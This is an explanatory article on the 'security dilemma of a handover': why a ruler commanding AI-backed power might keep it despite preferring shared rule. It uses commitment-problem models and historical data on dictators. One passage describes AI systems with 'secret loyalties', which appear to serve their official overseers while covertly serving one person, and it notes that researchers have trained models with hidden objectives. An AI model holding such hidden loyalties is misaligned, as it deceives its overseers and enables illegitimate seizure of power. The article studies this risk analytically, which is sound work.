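# Why a willing ruler may not give up AI-backed power: the security dilemma of a handover

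## The ruler, the power and the choice to hand it over

The security dilemma of a handover is a problem in political theory and in the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). A person or small group that rules a society through advanced AI may sincerely come to prefer shared rule. They may still keep their power because a deputy, a foreign state or a later office-holder could seize whatever they give up, and because no one involved in the transfer can easily bind themselves to their promises. No such ruler exists, so the available evidence comes from past rulers, who governed through people. Any conclusion about AI is an inference from that evidence and from what researchers expect the technology to make possible.

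The *ruler* is the person or small group in control, such as a head of state, a general or the head of a company. *AI-backed power* is control over a society that depends more on commanding advanced AI systems, and the computers, weapons and institutions they run, than on people's cooperation. A *handover* transfers control over the AI systems, and the right to decide their use, from the ruler to a *recipient*. For example, a general who took command of a country's automated forces in an emergency may now want to hand them to the elected parliament. In other cases, the recipient might be a council, another person, an international body or even an AI system. A *rival* is someone who could seize control during the transfer, such as a staff officer. A *successor* is someone who lawfully comes to hold the power after the transfer is complete, such as a president who takes office a year or three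 generations later.

### What AI-backed power consists of

AI-backed power depends on model weights, the very large file of numbers that training produces and that determines how an AI system behaves. Anyone who has a copy of that file and enough computers can run the system, wherever the original is. The computers are scarcer than the file. According to Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A few companies therefore make or control most of this hardware, but they are in different countries, and a ruler who wanted all of it would have to take it from several owners.

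Weights and chips give someone power over a society only when they run something people cannot ignore, such as drones and other automated forces, police surveillance, tax collection, or the software a government uses to draft orders and check that officials carry them out. The authority to instruct these systems depends partly on law and passwords, and partly on whom the systems have been trained to obey. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar considers military systems trained to be loyal to a head of state personally instead of to the rule of law. She also considers a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person's interests while appearing to serve whoever is officially in charge of it. Researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, although Hadshar calls these very basic and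 easy to detect. If secret loyalties became hard to detect, a parliament could receive every password and still not control the systems.

Before AI, rulers needed other people to hold power. A head of state depended on a ruling coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn on the leader. Stead and Hobbs think that loyal AI systems could weaken or replace that coalition. Legal authority also depended on people, because, as *The Law of Constitutional Capture* argues, officials follow a legal system's basic rule about who leads when they expect other officials to follow it. Large undertakings needed enormous staffs. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Hadshar mentions a 1981 coup in Ghana that only ten soldiers carried out, but on the theory she follows, such coups succeed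 when other forces decide to stay out of the way, so even ten soldiers depend on what thousands of others do.

A king who abdicated left behind ministers and officers who could refuse the next king's orders. Someone who takes over a fully automated army and civil service can rule without other people's cooperation, as the old ruler could, and will be dangerous for the same reasons.

Software, unlike soldiers, can also be copied. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded on 18 December 2025, Hadshar pointed out that a billionaire who wants more human labour has to find willing people with the right skills, and that organisations stop gaining from extra staff beyond a certain size. With AI, the owner can run more copies, as far as money and computing hardware allow. Copying also means that a ruler who surrenders model weights may still have them on another disk, and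 that a thief who takes them leaves the owner's copy in place. A data centre, like a fortress, stands in one place, so a ruler who hands it over no longer has it.

How fast the power might grow is the most speculative question. Hadshar argues that once AI systems can do AI research, they may build better systems, which build better ones again, and the first developer to reach that point could pull far ahead. In the extreme case, it would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that its holder can get its way against all others and keep that position. But she also notes that the feedback may be weak, laggards may catch up, and abilities such as persuasion may have a low ceiling. If growth is fast, a small share that a rival steals, or that the ruler keeps back, could soon be worth more than everything handed over. If growth is slow, a handover would look more like past transfers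 of power, except for the copying and the lack of helpers.

Hadshar expects extreme concentration of power to be hard to reverse. Where machines do the work and the fighting, people have little leverage when they strike or rebel, and a government of AI systems could keep enforcing a dictator's values after the dictator dies. Earlier autocracies could end without the autocrat's consent, through events such as a revolt, the army's defection, or the autocrat's old age. If AI closes off most of these routes, the ruler's own decision to leave becomes one of the few that remain, so it matters a great deal whether a ruler who wants to leave can do so.

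### A ruler who would rather share

A *willing ruler* sincerely prefers shared rule to keeping power, if the sharing would last. Such a ruler wants other people to govern together, not merely to leave office. If parliament loses the automated forces to a coup within a month, the general has given up power without getting the lasting shared rule he wanted.

It is generous to assume that the ruler is willing to hand over power. Hadshar thinks it quite likely that the sort of person who would seize power has other bad traits, and that even a well-meaning ruler, once secure, would have no incentive to keep promoting other people's interests. She allows that someone might have taken power reluctantly, as the lesser evil while others raced to build unsafe AI, but she does not find this particularly compelling. Even a willing ruler may have jailed or killed people while rising to power.

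The assumption that a ruler is willing to give up power can be useful even if such rulers are rare. Autocrats are usually thought to cling to office because they enjoy it. That is enough to explain why a greedy ruler stays, but it does not show whether stepping down would have been safe. A ruler who is not greedy and still holds on must fear what would follow, or mistrust the people who promise that it will be all right. If those two motives are enough by themselves to keep a ruler in office, finding a better person for the job will not restore shared rule.

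### Fear of others and mistrust of their promises

Fear and mistrust correspond to two problems that writers on conflict treat separately. The first is the *security dilemma*, in which one party's efforts to protect itself make others less safe, and they respond in ways that endanger the first party. Suppose that, after a burglary down the road, one of two neighbours buys a large guard dog. The other neighbour, who has small children and a low fence, cannot tell how well the dog will behave and gets a bigger dog. The first neighbour now has a new reason for fear, though neither wished the other harm.

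Outsiders cannot easily tell a ruler who keeps command of automated forces purely for protection from one who means to use them. People who suspect an attack may prepare to sabotage or capture the forces, which gives the ruler a better reason to keep command. Hadshar worries about a similar "scramble for power" among people who do not yet rule, in which those who think everyone else is consolidating power may try to seize it first.

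A *commitment problem* arises when a deal would benefit all sides but fails because someone will later have both the power and a reason to break it. Suppose a householder wants a new roof, and a builder wants the job but needs the money in advance. Once paid, the builder would gain more by walking away than by doing the work, and a lawsuit would recover nothing if the builder has no assets. So the householder doesn't hire the builder, and both lose out.

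The contractor without assets is an example from *The Strategy of Conflict* by the economist Thomas Schelling. Schelling (1980) observes that textbooks list the right to be sued among a company's legal privileges. This right is useful because partners can rely on the promises of a company they can sue, and without it the company could not borrow or sign a contract. The contractor lacks the means to make a *credible commitment*, a promise that others believe because breaking it would be impossible or would leave whoever made it worse off than keeping it.

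Another of Schelling's examples is closer to the ruler's position. A kidnapper would like to let his prisoner go, and the prisoner would gladly swear never to inform on him, but they may find no way to make the oath binding, because the prisoner will have every reason to talk once he is free. A ruler whose society offers him an amnesty faces the same problem, since the society may be unable to bind itself to the offer. The society also has trouble relying on the ruler's promise, because a ruler who swears to leave for good may have kept a copy of the AI's weights.

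One can tell the two problems apart by imagining that everyone could read each other's minds today. The neighbours would see that neither means any harm, and could send the dogs back. The householder would be hardly better off, because the builder may honestly intend to do the work now and still give in to temptation next week. Better evidence about intentions can therefore ease a security dilemma, but solving a commitment problem requires changing what people will be able to do later or the consequences they will face for doing it. A handover is likely to involve both problems, so a ruler might clear up every misunderstanding with parliament and still have no assurance about what the parliament after next will do.

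### Ancient statements of the problem

Ancient Greek writers knew the idea that a ruler may be unable to give up power safely. When Solon became chief magistrate of Athens in 594 BC, the city was divided between rich and poor, and leading men of both parties urged him to make himself tyrant. Plutarch's *Life of Solon* reports that he told his friends a tyranny was a lovely place, but there was no way down from it. Solon meant this as a reason not to become tyrant. Periander of Corinth was tyrant for forty years. Asked why, he answered that it is as dangerous to retire voluntarily as to be dispossessed, according to Hicks's translation (1925) of Diogenes Laertius, *Vitae philosophorum*. The same list of sayings has him remark that democracy is better than tyranny. Together the two sayings would make him a ruler willing to give up power, but Diogenes was writing some eight centuries later,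 and he adds that several authorities distinguished two Perianders, one a tyrant and the other a sage.

Under Pericles, the ruler of the Athenian empire was a whole city. During a plague, and after the Peloponnesians had ravaged the countryside a second time, the Athenians sent envoys to Sparta to ask for terms, without success. In *The Peloponnesian War* (Crawley's translation, in a 2022 adaptation), Thucydides then has Pericles tell the assembly that Athens can no longer give up its empire, because the empire is a tyranny. The Athenians may have done wrong when they seized it, "but to let it go is unsafe." Smith's translation, *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1919), has "dangerous to let go". Dale's *The history of the Peloponnesian War* (1851–52) describes the empire more mildly, as one held "as a tyranny", but all three translators agree that giving it up is dangerous. Pericles attributes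 the danger to the hatred that Athens had earned by ruling. The claim also suited him, because he was defending his own war policy before an angry crowd.

Xenophon's *Hiero*, an imaginary conversation between Hiero, tyrant of Syracuse, and the poet Simonides, comes closest to describing a willing ruler. Hiero complains that despotism is wretched, and Simonides asks why neither he nor any other despot has ever given it up. Hiero replies that the worst misery is that one cannot get rid of it, because no despot could repay everyone he has robbed, serve all the prison terms he has imposed, or give up a life for each man he has killed. Simonides then advises him to govern for his subjects' good. According to the interpretation in *The Hieron, the Memorabilia, and Philosopher-Kings*, even that would fail, because a selfless Hiero would bring down his own tyranny long before his citizens loved him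 enough to protect him.

Plutarch gives a contrary example in *Comparison of Solon and Publicola*. Publicola, an early Roman consul, received a tyrannical power and made it more democratic, and Plutarch honours him for this no less than he honours Solon for refusing such power. These anecdotes don't show how often tyrants who retired came to harm, but they do show that the fear is much older than AI and that rulers could state it frankly.

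### Why the question arises now

Research on AI and concentrated power has grown quickly in the past two years. Hadshar published her profile in April 2025 and updated it that December. On 21 January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a statement of the values it intends for its AI model Claude. *Claude's Constitution* counts a seizure of world power by a group of humans, including Anthropic's own employees, among the most catastrophic outcomes. Stead and Hobbs then defined extreme AI-driven power concentration as a situation in which AI enables one actor or a small group to gain enough power to disempower most people severely, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Their examples of entrenchment concern challenges from below and from outside, but the case of a willing ruler raises the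 question of whether the holder of the power could reverse it from above.

As of September 2025, Hadshar knew of only a few dozen people at a handful of organisations working on the risk, and of one public round of grants, worth $4 million. She lists measures to keep power from concentrating in the first place, including audits for secret loyalties, AI systems that follow the law, and wider access to the best models. These measures don't address what someone who already has such power and wants to give it up should do.

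That ruler is still hypothetical. Hadshar writes that no single institution today, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions, and that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company as much as 1%. In the December 2025 interview, she said she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stayed at its present level for ever. It is still worth asking early whether such a ruler could hand over power, because a handover needs someone to receive it. A ruler who decides to give up power after twenty years of automated government will need a parliament, courts and engineers who still know how to take over the systems, and by then there may be none.

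## The ruler's calculation

Suppose the parliament still exists and its engineers know how to run the general's automated forces. The general would rather live under shared rule than command those forces himself, but he doubts that shared rule would last. Two small models, with invented numbers, illustrate how this doubt affects his decision.

### How sure the ruler must be

Let K be the value the ruler places on keeping power, and S the value he places on lasting shared rule. For a willing ruler, S is higher than K. Let L be the value he places on control falling to the worst likely holder, such as a staff officer who captures the forces during the transfer and makes himself dictator. Let c be the ruler's personal loss on leaving, including lost income and status and the risk of prison or exile. The fates of past rulers offer some evidence about that risk. Let h be the chance that the handover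 holds.

A ruler who leaves gets S with chance h and L with chance 1 − h, and bears the personal loss either way. He therefore leaves only if

hS + (1 − h)L − c > K,

which is the same as requiring that h exceed

(K + c − L) / (S − L).

The top of the fraction is what the ruler risks, which is the gap between his present position and the worst outcome, plus his personal loss. The bottom is the gap between the best and worst outcomes that can follow if he leaves.

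| K | S | L | c | Chance of success he needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 60 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0.70 |
| 60 | 100 | −100 | 0 | 0.80 |

In the top row, the ruler thinks shared rule would be far better than his own and has nothing personal to lose. He still stays in power if he puts the handover's chance of success at just under 60%.

Small dangers add up, so even three chances in five may be harder to reach than it sounds. Suppose the general sees a 10% chance of each of three dangers: an officer seizes the forces during the transfer, a foreign state attacks while command is changing hands, or a later president turns the forces on the country. If these dangers are independent, h, the chance of escaping all three, is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. That is enough for the top row of the table, barely enough for the middle row, and too little for the bottom one. But independence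 is a guess. If the three dangers always struck together, h would be 0.90, and if no two ever struck together, it would be 0.70.

The ruler's choice also depends on how long he wants shared rule to last. If he puts the danger of a seizure at only 1% a year, shared rule has a 61% chance of surviving fifty years. This measure is too harsh, because it treats a collapse in the forty-ninth year as no better than one in the first month. But if he insists on a permanent arrangement, almost any yearly danger, however small, eventually pushes h below his threshold.

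### Why a ruler who cares more needs more assurance

Under the same condition, the largest chance of failure the ruler will accept is (S − K − c) / (S − L). In the top row of the table this is 40/100, or 40%. When L falls to −100 it is 40/200, or 20%, and if L were −1,000 it would be under 4%. The ruler's gain from a successful handover is 40 in each case, while the loss from a failed one grows.

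A ruler who regards a brutal successor as a catastrophe for millions of people will set L very low, and so will demand more assurance before giving up power than a ruler who cares little about the country. Given the same 73% chance of success and no personal loss, the conscientious ruler stays in power when the indifferent one would leave. His subjects see only that he has stayed, so they can't tell from this choice whether he is conscientious or greedy.

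In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One of their models produces a condition similar to the ruler's. In it, a foreign government believes that American leaders are restrained today, but fears that they will have become aggressive by the time they hold a decisive strategic advantage. It refrains from a preventive war only if the probability of that change is no greater than its loss from war divided by its loss from domination. To use invented figures again, if it would lose 10 from war and 100 from domination, it can tolerate a 10% risk. If it would lose 1,000 from domination, it can tolerate only 1%. The foreign government's alternative to trust is war, while the ruler's is to stay in power, but both can accept less risk as the outcome they fear gets worse.

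K leaves out the chance that the worst likely holder gets control even if the ruler stays, since the ruler may die without an heir he trusts or lose the forces in a coup. If that chance is q, keeping power is worth only (1 − q) × 60 + qL. With L at −100 and q at 10%, that comes to 44, and the chance of success that the ruler needs falls from 0.80 to 0.72. The general with his three 10% dangers should then leave, but only by a narrow margin.

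Including q also limits the uncomfortable result. As L gets worse, the chance of success that the ruler needs rises towards 1 − q rather than towards certainty. Someone who cared only about preventing the catastrophe should leave as soon as a handover is less likely to cause it than his continued rule is. Concern for the world is therefore a reason to stay only if the ruler believes that the power is safer with him, which may be easy to believe after he has held it for twenty years without mishap.

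### The value of waiting

The general can choose again next year, rather than only once as assumed so far. If he stays now, he can still leave later, but he cannot reverse a completed handover, because a parliament that commands the automated forces has no need to give them back.

Economists have studied this asymmetry in business investment. A firm that can postpone spending money it can't recover has a reason to wait even when the project already looks profitable, because it may learn something that saves it from a mistake. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) calculated the value of being able to wait when a project's benefits and costs both change unpredictably. In their simulations with reasonable parameters, the firm does best to wait until the benefits are twice the costs. They applied the same analysis to the decision to scrap a project, which is closer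 to the ruler's position. The ruler has the same reason to wait, but the factor of two does not apply to him because the zero on his scale of values is arbitrary, which makes ratios on that scale meaningless.

Suppose, in the case from the top row of the table, that parliament faces its first bitterly contested election next year. If parliament comes through it well, the general will put h at 0.9; if not, at 0.5. He thinks the two outcomes equally likely, so h is 0.7 today, and leaving now is worth 70 to him, against 60 for staying for good. The threshold alone favors leaving now. But if he waits for the election, he can leave on terms worth 90 if it goes well and stay, keeping his 60, if it goes badly, for an average of 75. Waiting is therefore better, provided that a year's delay reduces his payoff by less than 5.

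Next year may bring a border dispute, and the year after that a new, unknown party leader. If there is always something more to learn, delaying the handover looks prudent each time, and the ruler may never give up power despite never deciding to stay for good.

A ruler who calculated carefully would not wait for ever. McDonald and Siegel's firm invests once the benefits are high enough. Waiting has value only when it may bring information that would change the decision, and when that information is worth more than what is lost by delaying. If the general's real worry is what a parliament will do in sixty years, he can learn very little about it from next year's election.

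He may also be wrong to think that he can leave next year on the same terms. Engineers and judges who have no power to exercise will lose their skills, and officers who expect him never to leave may start planning to take the forces for themselves. If a year's delay lowered h by ten points whatever the election result, waiting would be worth 70 (the average of 80 and 60), the same as leaving now. If the delay did more damage than that, he should leave now.

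### Why promises do not close the gap

If h is too low, Parliament could try to raise it by promising to hold elections, keep the forces under joint command, and leave the general in peace. But the general may not be able to rely on this promise, for reasons explained in the literature on war.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines why governments that understand their interests ever fight. War harms both sides, so there should always be some settlement that both prefer to it. One answer concerns a state that is about to become much stronger than its neighbour. The rising state doesn't want the neighbour to attack while it is still weak, and would gladly promise to remain moderate. Once it is strong, however, it will do better by demanding more, and no court can enforce its promise. The neighbour foresees this, and attacks now if the power it expects to lose is large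 compared with the harm it expects from a war.

Neither side in this argument has to be greedy or mistaken. Each knows what the other wants and would like to avoid the costs of fighting. The declining state may not even expect an attack, but Fearon writes that "it fears the peace it will have to accept" when its rival has grown. His main illustration is 1914, when German and Austrian leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have had reason to push harder there, whatever it had intended earlier. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself. He thinks it probably made German leaders more willing to run a risk that also had other causes.

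Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, generalised the argument to cover politics inside a country. In his model, two parties have to divide a continuing flow of benefits and cannot bind themselves to any future division. Either can use force to secure some expected share, but force destroys some of the benefits. The share each could secure by force changes over time, and bargaining fails when this change is large and fast enough. Powell finds the same mechanism in existing models of coups, transitions to democracy and long civil wars.

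A handover is a large and fast change of this kind, and the ruler causes it himself. Let p be the share of what is at stake that he can secure by holding on, and d the cost of holding on. Let p' be the share that he could still secure by force after the handover, when any struggle would again cost him d. D is the discount factor, the weight that he gives to next year compared with this year, so that D = 0.9 means that something a year away counts for nine-tenths as much. He holds on if

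p − d > (1 − D) + D(p' − d).

The left side is what the ruler gets by staying, and the right side is what he gets by accepting the promise. In the year of the handover, which makes up 1 − D of the total, parliament can at most grant him everything he asks. In all the later years, which make up the remaining D, parliament controls the forces and must leave him only as much as he could win by fighting, p' − d.

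With D = 0.9, p = 0.9, p' = 0.1 and d = 0.05, staying is worth 0.85. The promise is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.145.

This inequality is Fearon's condition for a preventive war, written in different symbols. It somewhat understates what parliament can credibly promise, because parliament would also lose by a struggle and so could concede a little more than the ruler's bare minimum. Powell allows for this by asking what is the most that the stronger side can credibly offer. In his version, where force destroys a fraction d of the benefits, the promise is worth about 0.23 and staying in power about 0.86. In another form of his condition, bargaining fails when the shift in power is larger than the surplus that the two sides save by not fighting. If one year's benefits count as 1, the whole discounted future is worth 10 in this example. The shift in parliament's favour is then about 6.7 and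 the surplus is 0.5, so no division of the surplus can make up for the shift.

A larger loss from holding on (d) makes little difference. If d were 0.5, staying would still be worth 0.40. The ruler would then lose more by fighting after the handover than he could win, so the promise would be worth only the 0.10 he gets in the handover year.

A willing ruler does not want the spoils, so his "share" refers to the terms of the settlement he can secure, such as regular elections, joint command of the forces and the safety of the people who served him. The inequality compares how far he can secure those terms while he has the forces with how far he could still secure them after giving them up. The second figure may be close to zero even if he is unselfish.

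There are reasons to expect p' to be this low under AI-backed power, though this is an inference. A retired general's friends in an ordinary army might make his successors keep their word, but he would have no such friends in an automated one. In one of Powell's models, the faction in power has to give the faction out of power a large enough share to dissuade it from a coup or civil war, and the smaller this minimum share is, the more a faction will sacrifice to stay in office. The minimum may be almost nothing if people out of power have no soldiers or workers who could make trouble for the government. A former ruler could raise it by keeping a secret copy of the model weights, but then parliament would have good reason not to trust him.

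People often keep promises because they expect to deal with each other again. Fearon uses the example of two gunslingers to show when this fails. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, they may not manage to leave each other alone, however long they expect to be neighbours, because the one who trusts wrongly is dead and can't retaliate. A ruler who gives up his only means of power is in much the same position if the promise made to him is broken.

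Even if supreme command of the forces cannot be split, the general and parliament could agree to take turns holding it. The difficulty would come at the end of the first turn, when whoever has command must give it up. Powell similarly argues that indivisibility does not explain war. Two states that each want the same indivisible territory could draw lots for it, with odds that match their chances of winning a war, and both would be better off than if they fought. They don't do this because the loser of the draw can refuse to accept the result.

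Better information does not remove the difficulty either. Powell cites Fearon's observation that after a few years of civil war, each side usually has an accurate idea of the other's strength and resolve. Yet of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten.

Patell and Guest describe a problem that is particular to AI. A promise is more believable if breaking it carries a penalty, but people have to choose the penalty before power shifts. If advanced AI then brings enormous economic growth, a sum that looks ruinous today may be trivial by the time the promise falls due. A parliament that pledges to forfeit a fortune if it breaks its promise may therefore do little to reassure the general.

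### What the models leave out

In both inequalities, the ruler either keeps power or leaves. Powell describes a third option, which is to destroy the threat. A state that has to pay for its defence year after year may decide that this would be cheaper. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried in a letter to his secretary of state that the indefinite cost of deterring the Soviet Union would drive the United States to war or into "some form of dictatorial government". A ruler who is tired of guarding his systems against rivals might likewise arrest every possible rival, or attack the foreign state that he fears. So even if keeping power is expensive, he may not hand it over. Cheap automated guards could make him less tempted to attack, but they would also make it easier for him to stay indefinitely.

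The model also simplifies the ruler's situation. It assumes he hands over everything or nothing, but he might transfer power in stages, in which case Powell's condition limits how large a step can safely be. The ruler may also be several people, only some of whom would be safe after a handover. Finally, the threshold treats h as fixed, although a ruler can raise it by training the people who are to take over or lower it by dismissing them.

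Every value in the calculation is also the ruler's own. He may value his rule at 60, while the people who live under it value it at 20. If they agree with him about S and L, they would want him to leave whenever the handover had more than a one-in-five chance of holding, while he would wait for three in five. Fearon's article sets aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while others pay for it, and leaders whose judgement is biased. That simplification is reasonable for explaining how well-informed and sensible governments can still end up fighting, but it may leave out the most important factor when nobody can overrule the ruler.

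Small errors can change the decision. Suppose the true danger from officers, foreign states and later presidents is 10% each, so that h is 0.73 and a ruler who needs 0.60 should step down. If he puts each danger at 20%, he estimates h at 0.51 and stays. If he judges the dangers correctly but values his own rule at 75 instead of 60, he needs a chance of 0.75 and also stays. Self-serving judgement would push him towards both mistakes, and his advisers, who may lose their posts when he leaves, have little reason to correct him.

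## The ruler's own safety after leaving

A ruler who steps down may lose his freedom or his life, and that danger is probably the largest part of his personal loss, c. Parliament can promise the general a quiet retirement, but as with its other promises, he would have to rely on it after giving up the automated forces.

### How often former leaders come to harm

Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, traced 2,130 leaders of 164 countries who held power between 1919 and 2003. He called an exit regular if it followed the country's rules or established conventions, and irregular if it broke them, as in a coup, a revolt, an assassination or a foreign invasion. He recorded the most severe punishment each leader suffered in the first year out of office. About 8% of those who left regularly were exiled, imprisoned or killed. Among those removed irregularly by others, the figure was 80%, with 41% exiled,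 22% imprisoned and 18% killed.

The correlation doesn't show that a ruler will be safe if he leaves voluntarily and by the rules. Goemans counts voluntary retirements, term limits and lost elections as regular exits, and he does not report the retirements separately. Many of these leaders were democratic politicians, whom working courts would have protected in any case. Autocrats who retired by choice may also have had the best reasons to feel safe, such as a trusted heir or a clean record. Their safety after leaving is therefore weak evidence of what would happen to a ruler who has stayed because he is afraid.

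The records also stop a year after a leader leaves office. Goemans chose this limit so that punishment would reflect what leaders did in office rather than afterwards, but the records therefore miss any promise that a government breaks later. And because assassination counts as an irregular removal, some of the recorded deaths may be the removal itself rather than a punishment that followed it.

*Accountable for what?* (Escribà-Folch, 2013) covers only dictators, and found that 47% of those who lost power between 1946 and 2004 were jailed, exiled or killed as a consequence. That is a better starting point for a ruler with AI-backed power than either of Goemans's percentages, though it still combines dictators who fled a mob with dictators who negotiated their departure. An earlier article by Escribà-Folch found punishment more likely for personalist dictators, who hold power personally, and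 much less likely for those who ruled through an army or a single party. A ruler who governs through AI would probably resemble a personalist dictator, since he would leave behind no party or officer corps with an interest in protecting him.

Fear of a bad exit can make a ruler dangerous while he is still in power. Goemans describes how Idi Amin of Uganda purged his army in 1978, which provoked a mutiny, and then invaded Tanzania by sending troops after mutineers who had fled there. Goemans estimates that leaders who start an international conflict are less likely to be removed by irregular means, unless they lose a war. Giving a ruler a safe way out may therefore benefit even people who have no sympathy for him.

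### Why a new government may want him dead

A new government may punish its predecessor out of anger or a sense of justice. Debs (2016), in *Living by the Sword and Dying by the Sword?*, proposes that it could have a motive to punish a military dictator even if nobody held a grudge, because military dictators are specialists in violence and often remain a threat to whoever replaces them.

Debs models a game in three steps between a leader and several other factions. The leader first decides whether to turn the dictatorship into a democracy. The players then decide whether he leaves office and, if he does, whether to eliminate him. In the last step, the survivors divide a dollar, which stands for whatever they are competing over.

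Suppose, as an invented example, that a former ruler and three factions, each of strength 1, divide a dollar in proportion to their strength. If the former ruler's strength is also 1, everyone gets 25 cents. Killing him would raise each faction's share to 33 cents, a gain of about 8. If his strength is 3, he gets half the dollar and each faction gets 17 cents, so each would gain about 17 by killing him. If each faction counts the risk and disgrace of killing him as a loss of 10 cents, they will kill him if his strength is 3 but not if it is 1.

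Here the former ruler is the one who cannot make a credible promise. If he is still strong, he would gladly promise to take only the share a weak man would get, but he could still take more, so even a sincere wish to retire does not help him.

The leader foresees this in the first step and considers what democracy would change. If people win office through elections, the ability to use violence matters less in the final division. Suppose elections reduce the strong man's effective strength from 3 to 1. The factions would then gain only 8 cents each by killing him, less than it would cost them, so he would survive. The weak man would survive either way, so the strong man has more to gain from democracy. Debs therefore expects leaders with more capacity for violence to democratise more often.

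Chicago Policy Review's *What Makes Military Dictators Transition Out of Dictatorships?* explains why elections might make it safer for a dictator to leave. Voters tend to dislike violent candidates, so the winners are less likely to be skilled at violence. If a former dictator threatens to return by force, the public will openly oppose him, so he is less of a danger to the winners. The winners would also lose popularity if they killed him.

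The same review gives Debs's figures for 1946 to 2004. When another autocrat took over, successors killed 28 of 203 military dictators (14%) and 21 of 275 other dictators (8%). After a transition to democracy, the new governments killed none of the 51 military dictators or 45 others. At the rates under autocratic successors, about seven deaths would be expected among those military dictators and three among the others. The review also mentions three officers who stepped down and opened the way to elections: Elias Ramaema of Lesotho, Gregorio Álvarez of Uruguay and Henri Namphy of Haiti.

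The zeros depend partly on how the cases are classified. *Dealing with Dictators* (Albertus and Menaldo, 2014) lists Nicolae Ceaușescu, whom a firing squad shot in December 1989, as the last dictator before Romania became a democracy. Dictators may also be more willing to democratise where they already expect mercy. Still, the difference is large, and it fits the mechanism Debs proposes.

The evidence suggests that the general would be safer handing over to a parliament than to a strongman he chose himself. But if an officer then seizes control of the forces and makes himself dictator, the general will face the kind of successor who most often kills predecessors. He is therefore likely to lose more personally if the handover fails.

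### Immunity, amnesty and exile

Immunity from prosecution is the obvious way to protect a ruler who leaves, but Albertus and Menaldo give two reasons why a dictator may not trust it. The opposition leaders who negotiate with him may gain politically by breaking their word once he is gone. Democracy may also bring to power people who took no part in the bargain and feel even less bound by it. A ruler may correctly judge that the present party leaders are honest and still not know who will be justice minister in fifteen years.

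Exile puts some distance between the ruler and these people, but makes him depend on his host. Charles Taylor resigned as president of Liberia in 2003, with rebels surrounding the capital, in return for asylum in Nigeria. *What shall we do with the bad dictator?* (Larcom, Sarr and Willems, 2013) recounts that Nigeria later handed him to an international court, reportedly in exchange for debt relief, and that the court sentenced him to 50 years in prison in 2012. By contrast, Idi Amin, whose regime may have caused 300,000 deaths, lived on the top two floors of a Saudi hotel until he died in 2003, and the Saudis paid him a monthly allowance on condition that he stayed out of politics.

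Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch count 52 countries that have hosted at least one exiled dictator since 1946. A recent example is Yahya Jammeh of Gambia, who refused to accept his defeat in an election. They describe how West African states threatened to remove him by force before diplomats persuaded him to fly to Equatorial Guinea in January 2017. But *Where Do Ousted Dictators Go?* (Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch, 2017) also reports that exile is becoming less common. It cites Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, who faced an arrest warrant from the International Criminal Court (ICC) in 2011 and fought to the death. *I'll Be Back?* (Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch, 2023) reports that exiled rulers can destabilise politics and increase conflict in their home countries. This gives a new government a reason to want its predecessor in custody.

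Threats to punish a dictator are as hard to keep as promises of mercy. Larcom and colleagues point out that other governments want would-be dictators to expect severe punishment, because this deters atrocities. Once a dictator is committing atrocities, though, the same governments may prefer to offer him amnesty so that he will leave. In their model, the ICC makes it harder, but not impossible, for governments to go back on a threat of punishment. If the dictator does enough harm, they will still do so to be rid of him.

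Suppose, with invented numbers, that these governments would lose 50 by breaking the threat and 30 by leaving the dictator in place, so they offer him nothing. If he wants an amnesty, he must do enough further damage to raise their loss from leaving him in place above 50. If the court raises their loss from breaking the threat to 80, he must do more damage still. Larcom and colleagues therefore predict that firmer threats will produce fewer brutal dictators, but that those who take power will behave worse. They illustrate this with Joseph Kony, whose rebel army in Uganda had been fairly inactive until the ICC indicted him in 2005. His army later carried out massacres. They also mention the Congolese rebel Bosco Ntaganda, who stepped up his attacks after an indictment but eventually surrendered. These examples fit the theory, but two cases are too few to establish it.

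By this argument, a willing ruler who has already stopped the arrests and killings has less to bargain with than one who continues them. Other governments lose little by leaving him in power, so they have little reason to offend his victims by offering him an amnesty.

### A constitution written before departure

A ruler who can write the rules his successors will govern under need not rely on their goodwill. Albertus and Menaldo tested whether this works by examining 113 transitions to democracy between 1875 and 2004 and recording whether the last dictator before each one suffered exile, prison or death within a year. In 54 cases the new democracy began under a constitution written by the dictatorship, and five of these dictators (9%) suffered one of those fates. In the other 59 cases, where the democracy wrote a new constitution or revived an earlier democratic one, 14 dictators (24%) did.

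The difference of about 15 percentage points remained when Albertus and Menaldo controlled for factors such as the dictator's age and years in office, the country's income, and civil war. Even so, a dictator strong enough to impose a constitution might have been strong enough to escape punishment without one. To address this, they used only the variation in constitutions that they could attribute to the state's age and whether the dictatorship had an effective legislature. This method works if those two factors affect a dictator's fate only through the constitution, which is debatable because an old state with a working legislature may also have calmer politics and better courts. They support this assumption by noting that Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines was powerful but left no such constitution and had to go into exile, while B. J. Habibie of Indonesia was weak, kept the inherited constitution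 and came to no harm.

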